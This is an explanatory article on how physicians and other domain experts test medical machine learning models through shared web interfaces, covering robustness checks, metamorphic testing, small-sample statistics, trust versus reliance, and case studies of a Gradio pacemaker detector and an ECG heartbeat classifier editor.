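# Domain experts testing machine learning models through shared interfaces: robustness checks and trust

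## How an expert can test a model without seeing inside it

A machine learning model is a program that its developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Hospitals and companies apply such models to scans, heartbeat recordings, clinical notes and messages from patients. Physicians are the most likely to notice a medically absurd answer, but few can read a model's code. They can still test the model through a shared interface, a web page or application that lets people other than the developers submit inputs and see the outputs. The physician enters a case, reads the answer, then alters the case and sees whether the answer changes.

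The physician here is a domain expert, someone skilled in the field where the model is used but who need not know machine learning. The expert usually aims to judge the model's robustness, which is how consistently it is correct when inputs vary in ways that occur in practice.

Software engineers have long used black-box testing, which judges a program only by its outputs for chosen inputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this practice to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, with a method called CheckList. The method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial products whose makers don't allow that access.

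### What the tester has and lacks

The tester has the model's inputs, its outputs and knowledge of the field. The output may be only a label, such as "benign", or a label with a probability. The probability is much more useful because it can change before the label does.

The tester does not have the training data or the parameters, the numbers set during training. So a dermatologist who uploads a textbook photograph and gets the right answer cannot tell whether the developers trained the model on it. The tester often does not know the model's version either. Ribeiro and colleagues identified the commercial services they tested by the month of testing, November 2019, and reported similar results in April 2020. A company can replace the model behind an unchanged web page, so a date is less reliable than a version number, but it is often the best label available.

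A specialist may, however, think of cases that the developers' test set omits. Developers usually hold back part of their data and measure accuracy on it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this part tends to share the biases of the rest, and that a single accuracy figure does not show where the model fails. This kind of testing is weakest for rare conditions. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark of 21,139 intensive-care records, 13.2% of which ended in death. The study reserved 15% of the records for testing, which leaves roughly 420 deaths to represent every way a patient can deteriorate. An intensive-care physician can name dangerous combinations of vital signs that may not occur in any of those 420 cases.

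### Three checks

The simplest test is to submit a new case whose answer is already known. A radiologist might upload a wrist X-ray with a faint fracture that a later scan confirmed. CheckList includes the same kind of test for language, with short sentences that have an obvious right answer. One set put a negation in front of a positive verb, as in "I didn't love the food", and Google's commercial service for detecting a text's sentiment failed on 76.4% of them.

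An invariance check makes an edit that should leave the model's output unchanged. The standard clinical example is rotating a photograph of a mole, since orientation has no bearing on whether the mole is malignant. Another is adding a misspelling to a clinical note. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines, the predictions of the Microsoft, Google and Amazon services changed in 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of cases, respectively. Replacing one place name with another changed more predictions, at 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8%.

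In an expected-change check, an expert edits an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. A cardiologist can paint over the pacemaker in an ultrasound image and see whether a pacemaker detector still reports one. Pias and colleagues ran such checks on models that predict death in hospital, using the Glasgow Coma Scale. The scale scores a patient's eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6), and lower scores mean worse injury. For a patient with full marks for eyes and speech and a movement score of 3, one neural network predicted a 0.58 risk of death. When the movement score was lowered to 1, the predicted risk fell to 0.01, when it should have risen. Logistic regression, the simplest model in the comparison, gave every severe injury a risk of at least 0.3.

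The researchers in that study also went beyond black-box testing by generating 12 cases from the network's gradients and mapping which of its neurons responded. The edits to coma scores and vital signs didn't require access to the network's internals, and a clinician could have made them through a web form.

### Why an edited case needs no label

Invariance and expected-change checks are practical for a busy specialist with undiagnosed cases because, unlike known-answer tests, they don't require the correct answer for each case.

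The idea comes from software engineering. A tester normally needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right, but many programs have none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. If it returns a distance of 34 from point *c* to point *a*, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But the tester can run the program again from *a* to *c*. If the distances differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the true distance. Chen and colleagues named the technique metamorphic testing because each new test case evolves from an old one. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the simpler example of a program that computes sines, which must satisfy sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) whatever the sine of *x* is.

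Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for case *x*, and let *T*(*x*) be the edited case. An invariance check passes if *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). An expected-change check on a risk score passes if *f*(*T*(*x*)) > *f*(*x*). Neither formula includes the true diagnosis. Testers usually add a tolerance so that trivial changes do not count. For example, when Ribeiro and colleagues added an insult to a tweet, they recorded a failure only if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. If a system gives varying answers to identical input, as chatbots commonly do, the tester also has to submit the unedited case several times to distinguish the effect of the edit from chance variation.

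This matters more in medicine than in route-finding because medical records are a doubtful source of correct answers. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) argue that clinical data hold no real ground truth, since a record shows only one of the many paths a patient could have taken and reflects any biases that shaped the treatment. They therefore ignored the recorded outcomes. Instead, they changed the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 hospital admission notes and compared the outputs of three language models that predict diagnoses and death. The models were within two percentage points of one another on the conventional accuracy measure, but they responded quite differently to the changes. Predicted mortality followed the patient's age closely in CORe, but barely changed in BioBERT until the note described a patient over 90.

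Comparing two outputs can miss errors, because the two can agree and both be wrong. A classifier that answers "benign" to every photograph passes every rotation check, and a dermatologist would expose it only by submitting a confirmed melanoma or by making an edit that ought to change the answer. When a check does fail, the tester knows that at least one output is wrong, but not necessarily which one.

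### When an edit is a fair test

These tests work only if the expert is right about what effect the edit should have. Reversing the route, for example, is a valid test only if every road runs both ways. With one-way streets, the distance from *a* to *c* may correctly differ from the distance from *c* to *a*, so Chen and colleagues exclude the test there. They suggest another test that still works in that case, which is to split the route at a point along it and check that the two partial distances add up to the original.

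When an edit to a patient's gender changes a model's prediction, the screen shows only a different number, and it takes medical knowledge to tell whether the change is a fault. When van Aken and colleagues changed the patient's sex in clinical notes, BioBERT gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, which is medically plausible because of anatomy. A programmer checking for bias might wrongly count that as a failure. The same study found that all three models lowered the predicted risk of death when a note described the patient as transgender. The researchers attributed this to the youth of most transgender patients in the training data, which contained only seven mentions of them. The lower prediction could harm an older transgender patient.

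*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes choosing which relations to test as manual work that requires a deep understanding of the system and its field. Software can generate thousands of edits but cannot confirm that they are valid. *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021) found that small changes to clinical text caused models to make errors, and that some automatic methods of changing text produce samples that a person must validate. For example, deleting one short word can reverse the meaning of a note by turning "no chest pain" into "chest pain".

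Experts can also make flawed edits. An edit may change more than the expert intends. For example, painting over a device in an image removes the device but adds a flat patch with sharp edges, and the model may be responding to the patch. The edited case may also be one that rarely occurs. This objection applies to the coma-scale example above, since a patient who converses normally can usually also move on command. The failure is real, but a clinician might reasonably worry more about the near-zero risk that the same network predicts for some severe injuries.

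### What a handful of cases can show

Experts who test by hand typically try ten or twenty cases. Suppose a model passes them all. How bad could it still be?

If the model fails a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

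which for larger samples is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers know the shortcut as the rule of three and use it for side effects that a trial did not observe; *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends it for samples above 30.

If a model handles ten test cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Twenty cases without a failure lower that bound to 14%. Lowering it below 5% takes 59 such cases, and reaching 1% takes about 300. The bound also depends on the confidence level, which the exact formula lets the user vary, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes. At 99% confidence, the bound for twenty cases is 21%.

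If a model fails on 5% of cases, a tester who tries twenty random cases has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of seeing at least one failure. About one in three testers would therefore see no failures. With only ten cases each, six in ten would see none.

The arithmetic assumes that the test cases are drawn independently and at random from the cases the model will be used on, which is not true of cases an expert picks by hand. For example, if a skin classifier fails on half of all blurred photographs and never on sharp ones, and one photograph in ten is blurred, its true failure rate is 5%. A dermatologist with a good camera submits 300 sharp photographs, sees no failures, and computes an upper bound of 1%. A colleague who suspects the weakness submits only blurred photographs and sees half of them fail. Neither figure estimates the failure rate in practice, and adding more cases of the same kind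 would not help.

Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

Using a large number of test cases does not solve the problem either. Pias and colleagues ran a stress test in the usual sense: they planned a set of variations and counted the failures. They built 177,507 intensive-care test cases, but made 126,950 of them by modifying five patients' records. Their main result, that the models failed to recognise 66% of injuries, is a share of constructed cases, so it does not mean that the models would miss two thirds of injured patients on a ward.

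A single wrong output, on the other hand, proves that a fault exists however the tester found it, as long as the case is realistic and the expected answer is correct. It is weak evidence of how often the model fails. Even one failure in twenty random cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 25%. Experts are therefore well placed to find faults that the developers did not know about, provided they test the kinds of cases where the model fails, but a few dozen tries give them little basis for certifying it as safe.

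### Choosing tests that one expects to pass

People often fail to test the cases that could prove them wrong. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in a classic experiment published in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, which he would mark as fitting or not. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2" and proposed triples that followed their guess, such as 6, 8, 10. These all fitted, so the participants grew confident. The actual rule was "any increasing numbers", and only a triple that violated their guess, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown them the mistake.

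Psychologists took this as evidence of a bias towards confirming one's beliefs. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued instead that people follow a positive test strategy, which means they examine cases in which they expect the property to be present. This differs from avoiding evidence against one's beliefs, and it often works well. Its success depends on how the guess relates to the truth, and Wason had deliberately designed a task in which it fails.

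The same distinction applies to a dermatologist who believes that a classifier flags melanomas. If it actually flags every dark lesion, it will correctly flag each dark melanoma she submits, which puts her in the position of Wason's participants. Only a harmless dark mole will reveal the fault. If the classifier instead misses melanomas under the fingernails, she can find the fault by submitting many kinds of melanoma, but not by submitting harmless moles. She cannot know beforehand which fault the classifier has, so she needs to test it with both melanomas and harmless moles. Klayman and Ha report that participants did far better on a variant of Wason's task that described the same problem as finding two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples, although they still tested each rule only with examples they expected to fit. A tester could likewise ask separately what makes a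 model answer "malignant" and what makes it answer "benign".

Software testers show a related habit. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people mostly tested the functions that the specification described and neglected what it left out. Greater expertise reduced this tendency only partly. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) found about four tests designed to show that a program works for every one that challenged it. Both studies are some thirty years old and involved ordinary software, so it is an inference that physicians testing a diagnostic model would behave the same way. The inference is fairly natural, because a product page that promises to detect melanoma works much like a specification and prompts visitors to upload an image of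 a melanoma.

Structure seems to help testers. CheckList is essentially a grid, with abilities such as handling negation as rows and kinds of check as columns, and its empty cells prompt testers to try things they would not otherwise think of. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, language-software practitioners who had the grid and its tools wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without them. Red teaming, an organised attempt to find a system's failures by writing inputs likely to expose them, counters the habit more directly by making failure the goal.

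### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

After an expert tries a model, researchers often record the expert's opinion of it as the result. Trust in this sense is a person's belief that a system will perform well, usually measured by questionnaire or interview. Reliance is what the person does with the output, measured by how often they follow it. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the research on these measures in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and warn that the level of trust does not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

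The three can differ widely. Suppose three physicians each decide whether to refer 100 patients, with advice from a model that is right for 80 and wrong for 20. Each physician rates the model 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire.

| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Physician B | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92 |
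| Physician C | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |

The questionnaire does not distinguish between A, B and C. The reliance rate is different for A but the same for B and C, even though B catches most of the model's errors and C rejects advice more or less at random. C would do better to follow the model blindly, as A does.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two finer measures of reliance than the plain rate. Switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the system's. Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates and measures how far people move towards the advice. For example, a physician who first puts a risk at 40%, sees the model's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Like the reliance column above, neither measure records whether people should have followed the advice.

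To measure appropriate reliance, researchers therefore need cases where they know the model is wrong. A demonstration in which the model gets everything right can raise trust, but it gives the expert no bad advice to reject. There is also little evidence about experts. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices.

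## A cardiologist tests a pacemaker detector through a web link

Around 2019, a machine learning researcher and a cardiologist were developing a model to detect whether a patient had a pacemaker from a single frame of a heart ultrasound, or echocardiogram. Each month the cardiologist provided new videos, and the researcher retrained the model on the larger collection and reported its accuracy. The cardiologist had never tried the model on an image because the researcher had never shared it.

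Abid, Abdalla and colleagues (2019) describe this routine in *Gradio*, along with what happened when they gave the pair a different one. Their free software package, also called Gradio, lets people use a model through a web page. They argue that the one-way routine leaves specialists unable to judge when a model works well, and that specialists tend to distrust the finished product. The routine also means that nobody tests the model on the artefacts of real practice, which specialists usually know about and a fixed dataset may not contain.

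### What twelve researchers asked for

Abid and colleagues interviewed 12 machine learning researchers who worked with specialists in other fields, and drew four design requirements from their answers:

- The package should handle text, images and audio, and work with models from at least three common toolkits (scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch).
- A developer should be able to share a model by sending a link, ideally without repackaging the model or uploading it to a server.
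- The person who opens the link should be able to alter the input, for example by cropping an image, covering part of it, editing text or adding noise to a recording.
- The page should also run inside notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, and inside ordinary websites where the public can try the model.

Being able to alter the input lets a specialist run invariance and expected-change checks. But all twelve interviewees were developers, so the list reflects what developers thought specialists would need. In the pilot, the cardiologist asked for two features that were not on the list, and neither man used the notebook option.

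### How the link works

In the 2019 version, a test through a shared link took five steps:

1. The developer writes a few lines of code that name the type of input, the type of output and the model, and switches on an option called "share".
2. Gradio creates a web page, opens an encrypted tunnel to the developer's computer and produces a public address.
3. The collaborator opens the address in a browser and drops in an image.
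4. The image travels through the tunnel to the developer's computer, which runs the model on it.
5. The output travels back and appears on the collaborator's screen. The wait is the model's running time plus any network delay.

The collaborator needs no special hardware or software, and the developer does not have to hand over the model. But the link works only while the developer's machine is running.

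If an answer is wrong, the collaborator can press a button to flag it. Gradio then sends the input, the output and an optional message to the developer's computer. Abid said in *Quick, beautiful web UIs for ML apps*, an episode of the Practical AI podcast, that the flagged samples collect in a file that opens as a spreadsheet, and that the developer can study them or retrain the model on them. The episode was recorded after Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models, bought Gradio.

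Physicians also need to know who else could see an uploaded scan. Abid and colleagues described Gradio's original tunnel as secure, but according to Averlon's vulnerability notice, *CVE-2023-25823*, versions before 3.13.1 sent a private key to every user who connected, which could let them into other people's demos. Gradio has since replaced the tunnel, and its *Share Links and Share Servers* describes a newer encrypted route with links that expire after 72 hours. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) reports further faults, including one that let an attacker divert a user's traffic and steal uploaded files.

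### What an AUC of 0.93 means

The pacemaker detector had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.93. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a pacemaker than to a randomly chosen image without one. This detector would therefore rank about 93 of 100 such pairs correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

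A cardiologist cannot tell from the AUC how often the answer on the screen is wrong, because that also depends on the score above which the model answers "pacemaker" and on how common pacemakers are. For example, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 might catch 85% of pacemakers and raise a false alarm on 15% of the other scans. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a pacemaker, it would correctly report 85 pacemakers and falsely report 135. The AUC also doesn't show which part of the image the model responds to, a question the cardiologist turned to almost immediately.

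### The session

Abid and colleagues taught the pair to use the package and then observed them. The researcher took about ten minutes to set it up on the lab server that ran his model and sent the cardiologist the link. The cardiologist started testing the model's robustness of his own accord, treating it as a challenge to make the model fail.

He began with an image from his own computer in which the pacemaker was easy to see, and the model answered correctly. He then covered the pacemaker completely with the page's paint tool and submitted the image again. The answer switched to "no pacemaker", and both men sighed with relief. He moved on to harder images, which the model generally classified correctly, and painted over other regions for comparison. The main exception was flipping images left to right, which usually had a large effect on the model's accuracy.

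| What the cardiologist did | Kind of check | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted an image with an obvious pacemaker | Known answer | Correct | A model that always answers "no pacemaker" |
| Painted over the pacemaker | Expected change | Answer switched | A model that relies only on clues elsewhere in the image |
| Painted over other regions | Invariance | Generally robust | A model that answers "no pacemaker" whenever it receives a painted image |
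| Submitted harder images | Known answer | Generally correct | A model that succeeds only on obvious cases |
| Flipped images left to right | Invariance | Accuracy suffered | Nothing, since the check failed and exposed a dependence on orientation |

Painting over the pacemaker was the most informative check, because a model can give the right answer by detecting something other than the device. For example, if the hospital scanned most of its pacemaker patients on a machine that printed a logo in the corner of each frame, a model could learn to recognise the logo. It would then still predict a pacemaker after the cardiologist covered the device. The prediction changed, so the model cannot have relied on such a clue alone, at least for that image.

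The cardiologist's comparison with other regions helped test whether the patch of paint itself had caused the switch. If the model's answer changes only when the patch covers the pacemaker, the presence of paint alone cannot explain the change. Abid and colleagues do not give results for each region he covered, but they describe the model as generally accurate and robust across these tests.

A model could pass both painting checks and still not distinguish pacemakers from similar objects. *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms* (2020), which covers a similar detector from the same research group, says that metallic structures in the heart appear as bright echoes. A model that labeled any bright streak in roughly the right place as a pacemaker would still change its answer when the cardiologist covered the streak. He could expose this fault with a scan that contains another bright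 object, such as a catheter, but no pacemaker. Some of his harder images may have contained such objects, but the paper does not describe them. He could also have drawn a bright line on a scan without a pacemaker to test the model.

The researcher may also have trained the model on the cardiologist's own image. The cardiologist had supplied the entire dataset, and Abid and colleagues do not say whether the image on his computer came from one of the monthly batches. The painted version would still have been new to the model, which is another reason to give that check more weight.

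Another useful test is to give the model an input that fits none of its possible outputs. Abid told Practical AI about a program that recognises handwritten digits. His sister, who had no background in machine learning, drew a single dot, and he recalled that the program labelled it a seven. She objected that it should have given no answer. A pacemaker detector with only two possible outputs has the same limitation and would return one of them even for an ultrasound of a knee.

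### Whether a flipped ultrasound image is a fair test

Unlike a mole, a heart has a left and a right side. Pacemaker leads usually run into the right side, so the position of a bright line in the frame is a valid clue. A model that uses this clue has learned some correct anatomy, and very few patients have a mirrored heart.

However, clinicians do not all display the heart in the same orientation. In *Defining minimum image quality criteria for common diagnostic point‐of‐care ultrasound images* (2025), a position statement of the Society of Hospital Medicine, 97% of voters agreed that the orientation marker belongs at the upper right of cardiac images, but the statement adds that this may vary by institution or specialty. Practice varies even more for patients born with heart defects. *A practical guideline for performing a comprehensive transthoracic echocardiogram* (2022), from the British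 Society of Echocardiography, allows the tip of the heart to be at either the top or the bottom of the screen.

The flip is therefore a fair test for a detector that several hospitals will use, because some of them may display images differently. The failure matters much less for a detector that stays in one laboratory with a fixed convention. The developer can also correct it fairly easily, by adding flipped copies to the training data or by converting every image to the standard orientation before the model receives it. But if all the laboratory's images follow one convention, the developer would not see the problem in the detector's usual accuracy figures.

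### What the cardiologist sent back and asked for

The cardiologist flagged the images that the model got wrong but usually left the message blank. This hardly matters for a flipped image, since the researcher can see what happened. For a difficult case, the researcher would receive an ultrasound frame and a wrong answer but no medical explanation, which is the part he is least able to supply himself. A short menu of reasons might have drawn more explanations than an empty text box. The cardiologist also flagged only errors, so the researcher could not calculate a failure rate from the flags.

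The cardiologist asked for two additional features. One was a set of images preloaded on the page, so that he would not have to search his own computer. This would speed up testing but could also weaken it. If the developer chooses the images, they will probably come from data the developer has already used, and the cardiologist will no longer contribute awkward cases from the clinic.

He also wanted to see saliency maps, which the researcher had included in earlier updates. A saliency map colours an image according to how strongly each part affects the model's output. One common method uses gradients. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score for image *x*, and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the map shows the size of

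∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone becomes slightly brighter or darker. *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms* used gradient-based maps to identify the regions that mattered for its predictions.

The cardiologist hoped the map would help him choose which areas to cover. This makes sense because he can use the map to pick a region, then test it by painting over it, which is a much larger change than the gradient describes. He would also need to cover some areas that the map marks as unimportant, or he would run only the tests he expects the map to pass. The developer would have to build the map into the page, since computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. Without that access, a tester could make a rough map by covering one square of the image at a time and recording how far the score falls.

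### How much the pilot shows

Abid and colleagues report that the cardiologist gained "more confidence and trust" in this particular model. They give no questionnaire scores from before or after the session, and they did not test whether he became better at rejecting the model's wrong answers. His confidence rose even though he had just found a serious weakness. That may have been reasonable if he now trusted the model on ordinary images and doubted it on flipped ones, but they did not measure this.

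Abid and colleagues were surprised that both men were relieved, as if the two had expected the model to fail. They suggest that researchers doubt a model's robustness because they cannot alter images the way a specialist would, and that specialists doubt it because they have never used the model. If this is right, even the researcher who reported the good AUC still had some doubt that the model was robust.

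The pilot was short and involved only one pair of collaborators, as Abid and colleagues acknowledge. A handful of images is also too few to establish a low failure rate. Both participants had helped develop the model and presumably wanted it to work. A cardiologist from another hospital might have tried different images and been harder to convince.

Five of the six authors were affiliated with Gradio Inc., the company behind the package, so they had an interest in a good result. Abid also told Practical AI that he had been building the echocardiogram model himself, which suggests that the observers were close to the project. The 2019 paper is a better record of the session than this later account, in which Abid gives the AUC as 95%, says the cardiologist exclaimed that the model "actually works", and does not mention the flipped images.

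Later echocardiogram models also make errors that a cardiologist could look for. *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms* reports an AUC of 0.89 for detecting pacemaker leads. *Vision–language foundation model for echocardiogram interpretation* (2024) reports 0.84 for pacemaker or defibrillator leads with EchoCLIP, a general model with no training for that specific task. The 2019 checks would work on either model, since they need only an image and the model's answer.

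### From a single link to a million demos

The pilot depended on a cardiologist who already worked with a developer. *An online platform for interactive feedback in biomedical machine learning* (Abid, Abdalla and Abid, 2020) introduced GradioHub to reach clinicians without such a contact. The website let clinicians and biomedical researchers try a curated set of models on data from outside the training set. The article discloses that its first five authors were affiliated with Gradio Labs.

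Hugging Face now hosts such demos, called Spaces, on a much larger scale. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, counted 1,063,489 Spaces on 3 February 2026. Gradio runs the large majority of those that declare which model they use. People also still use temporary links like those in the pilot. According to Gradio, more than 5,000 apps are shared this way at any given time.

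But most models have no demo. Wang and colleagues found that 57,414 of the 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face, or 2.24%, had a declared link to at least one Space. The most-linked tenth of these models accounted for 79.8% of all links. The true share of models with a demo is probably higher, because most Spaces do not declare the models they use. Even so, a physician who picks a model at random would probably not find a demo for it. Since 2023, more than 90% of the links have connected a model to a Space from a different account, so a physician who flags an error on such a page may reach someone who did not train the model and cannot easily correct it.

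These counts do not show how many visitors are specialists or how many of them test anything. Wang and colleagues found that text and image generators were increasingly prominent among models with demos, and much of the traffic may therefore be unrelated to medicine.

Public demos also carry a privacy risk. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public apps on three hosting platforms and found that several platforms let anyone read the apps' running logs, which can contain text that users submitted. Physicians can test these demos more safely with invented cases than with patient records.

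### Whether clinicians test the new tools

Many recent medical models have a web page that clinicians could use, but developers sometimes check only that the software runs. In *DR-LabStack*, Xu, Liu and Liang (2026) built a site for clinicians that predicts diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, from laboratory results and other patient data. The site offers four models that other researchers developed. In September 2026, they tested it by sending 62 requests to the server software and running 24 scenarios in a browser, all with made-up inputs. They recruited no participants and state that clinical effectiveness and usability for clinicians still need evaluation.

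These checks found faults that would concern a clinician. All four forms let the tester submit −999 as the first value, and the server accepted a code for nerve damage that lay outside the permitted range. Xu and colleagues also changed laboratory values by 5%, but only to confirm that the software passed numbers correctly to the models. A diabetes specialist could use a similar edit as an expected-change check. She might raise HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, and expect the predicted risk to rise. The page would often hide the change because it displays only "High Risk" or "Low Risk".

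*MHub.ai* (2026) describes a platform that provides a real example and a reference output with each medical imaging model. Its software can rerun the example to check that the model works reproducibly on a new computer. This check is useful to a hospital that wants to install the model, but it does not involve a radiologist looking for cases the model gets wrong. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* (2025) comes closer to the 2019 pilot. It presents a Gradio page as a way for junior doctors to try a chest X-ray classifier and give feedback, but the page is not itself evidence that doctors found the model robust.

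Other developers have compared their tool with clinical practice. *Analysis and application of a machine learning-based assisted diagnosis method* (2026) describes a Gradio page that uses 23 clinical features to predict whether a patient has myofascial pelvic pain syndrome, a condition in which the pelvic muscles cause chronic pain. In January and February 2026, the researchers tried it at a hospital in Zhengzhou on 50 women suspected of having the syndrome, and it agreed with the clinical diagnosis in 46. With so few patients, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 81% to 98%. The value of this result also depends on how many of the women had the syndrome. If 45 of them did, a tool that always predicted the syndrome would have agreed with the doctors in 90% of cases.

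## Physicians edit heartbeat recordings to check a classifier

An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is harder to edit sensibly than an image, where the cardiologist testing the pacemaker detector could just paint over the device. A physician who redraws part of the curve by hand will probably produce a heartbeat that no patient could have. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, designed an ECG editor with help from a cardiologist. They then watched 11 physicians and three medical students use it on a model that sorts heartbeats into types.

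### The classifier and its rare classes

A normal heartbeat on an ECG starts with a small bump called the P wave as the upper chambers of the heart activate. A tall spike called the QRS complex follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and then a rounded T wave as they recover. The model gives a recording of a single beat one of four labels: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts above the ventricles), ventricular ectopic (an extra beat that starts in the ventricles) or fusion (a normal and a ventricular beat merged into one).

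Suresh and colleagues trained a neural network on 81,123 heartbeats and tested it on another 20,284. They copied its design from *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018). The network labelled 98.3% of the test beats correctly, which is less impressive than it sounds because a program that called every beat normal would score about 89%.

| Class | Share of beats | Accuracy | Approximate errors in the test set |
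|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% | 99.6% | 72 |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2.7% | 70.5% | 162 |
| Ventricular ectopic | 7.1% | 95.7% | 62 |
| Fusion | 0.8% | 70.4% | 48 |

The last column shows each class's share of the 20,284 beats multiplied by its error rate. Supraventricular beats make up less than 3% of the data but nearly half of the errors. If all four classes counted equally, the model's accuracy would be 84%. Developers often address this kind of imbalance with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of rare examples to the training set. Kachuee and colleagues used it and reported an average accuracy of 93.4% on a test set with roughly equal numbers from each of five classes. Suresh and colleagues left augmentation out to test whether their interface would reveal the shortage of rare beats.

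The model and the study's participants also had less information than the cardiologists who labelled the beats. The cardiologists could see what came before and after each beat, so they could tell whether it arrived early, which is one of the main signs of an ectopic beat. Kachuee and colleagues' excerpts start at the peak of the QRS complex and continue for 1.2 times the typical interval between beats. This cuts off the labelled beat's own P wave and the first half of its QRS complex, but usually includes the next beat's P wave. Several participants looked for a P wave to decide whether a beat was supraventricular, so they may have been examining the next beat's P wave.

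All the recordings came from 47 people, an average of more than 2,000 beats each. Kachuee and colleagues describe setting aside individual beats for testing rather than whole patients. A model trained on some of a patient's beats may score higher on that patient's other beats than it would on beats from a new patient.

### Highlights and similar examples

Suresh and colleagues used a feature-importance display as their baseline. It showed the predicted label, its probability and the heartbeat with influential segments highlighted, much like a saliency map. They computed the highlights with LIME, a common method that repeatedly alters parts of the input and estimates each part's influence from the changes in the output.

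Participants often could not connect the highlights to medicine. One student asked whether a highlighted section mattered for its height or its width, which the display could not show. Another noticed that the highlights sometimes fell on segments the student would also consider, even though the prediction still looked wrong.

The alternative display shows the 50 training beats that the model treats as most similar to the new one. The network's final hidden layer turns each beat into 32 numbers, which summarise its shape in whatever way the network found useful during training. If *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the *i*th of these numbers for beat *x*, the distance between two beats is

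*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[ Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ(*x*) − *h*ᵢ(*y*))² ]

The software finds the 50 training beats nearest by this distance and predicts their majority label. A bar chart shows the label counts, and a row of coloured dots shows the beats in order of similarity. The user can select any of the dots to overlay those beats. The model has found a consistent group if the curves nearly coincide; if they differ widely, either the training data contain few beats like the one being classified or the network has learned a poor measure of similarity.

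The neighbouring heartbeats give a physician much more to examine than a probability does. In one case from the paper, 30 neighbours were supraventricular and 20 were normal. Many of the more distant normal neighbours had a taller T wave than the supraventricular ones, so a physician could check the new beat's T wave height and decide which group it resembled. Participants also questioned the labels. One physician asked why some abnormal-looking neighbours were labelled "normal", a reasonable question given that the original labellers had seen the surrounding beats.

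However, the display requires the training data and access to the network's internals. Hospitals seldom have these for a commercial product, but physicians can still test it by editing recordings.

### Four edits that a cardiologist would recognise

In the editor, users can amplify the curve to make it taller, dampen it to make it flatter, stretch it to make it wider or compress it to make it narrower. They can apply each operation to the whole excerpt or to a selected segment, such as the QRS complex. After every edit, a new row shows the altered beat and its 50 neighbours, and lines connect the neighbours that appear in both rows.

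Suresh and colleagues chose the operations in discussion with a cardiologist because they wanted edits that match how specialists think. A physician has expectations about how a wider QRS complex should affect the classification, but not about the effect of changing the 63rd number in a recording. A slight edit can test whether the classification stays the same, and a larger one can test whether it changes as expected.

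An edit with a clear clinical name can still change more than the user intends. Suppose a physician wants to widen the QRS complex and stretches a whole excerpt by a factor of 1.5. The QRS complex widens from 80 to 120 milliseconds, but the interval between beats also grows from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, which lowers the heart rate from 75 to 50 beats a minute. If the classifier's label changes, the physician cannot tell whether width or timing was responsible. Stretching only the QRS complex avoids most of this problem.

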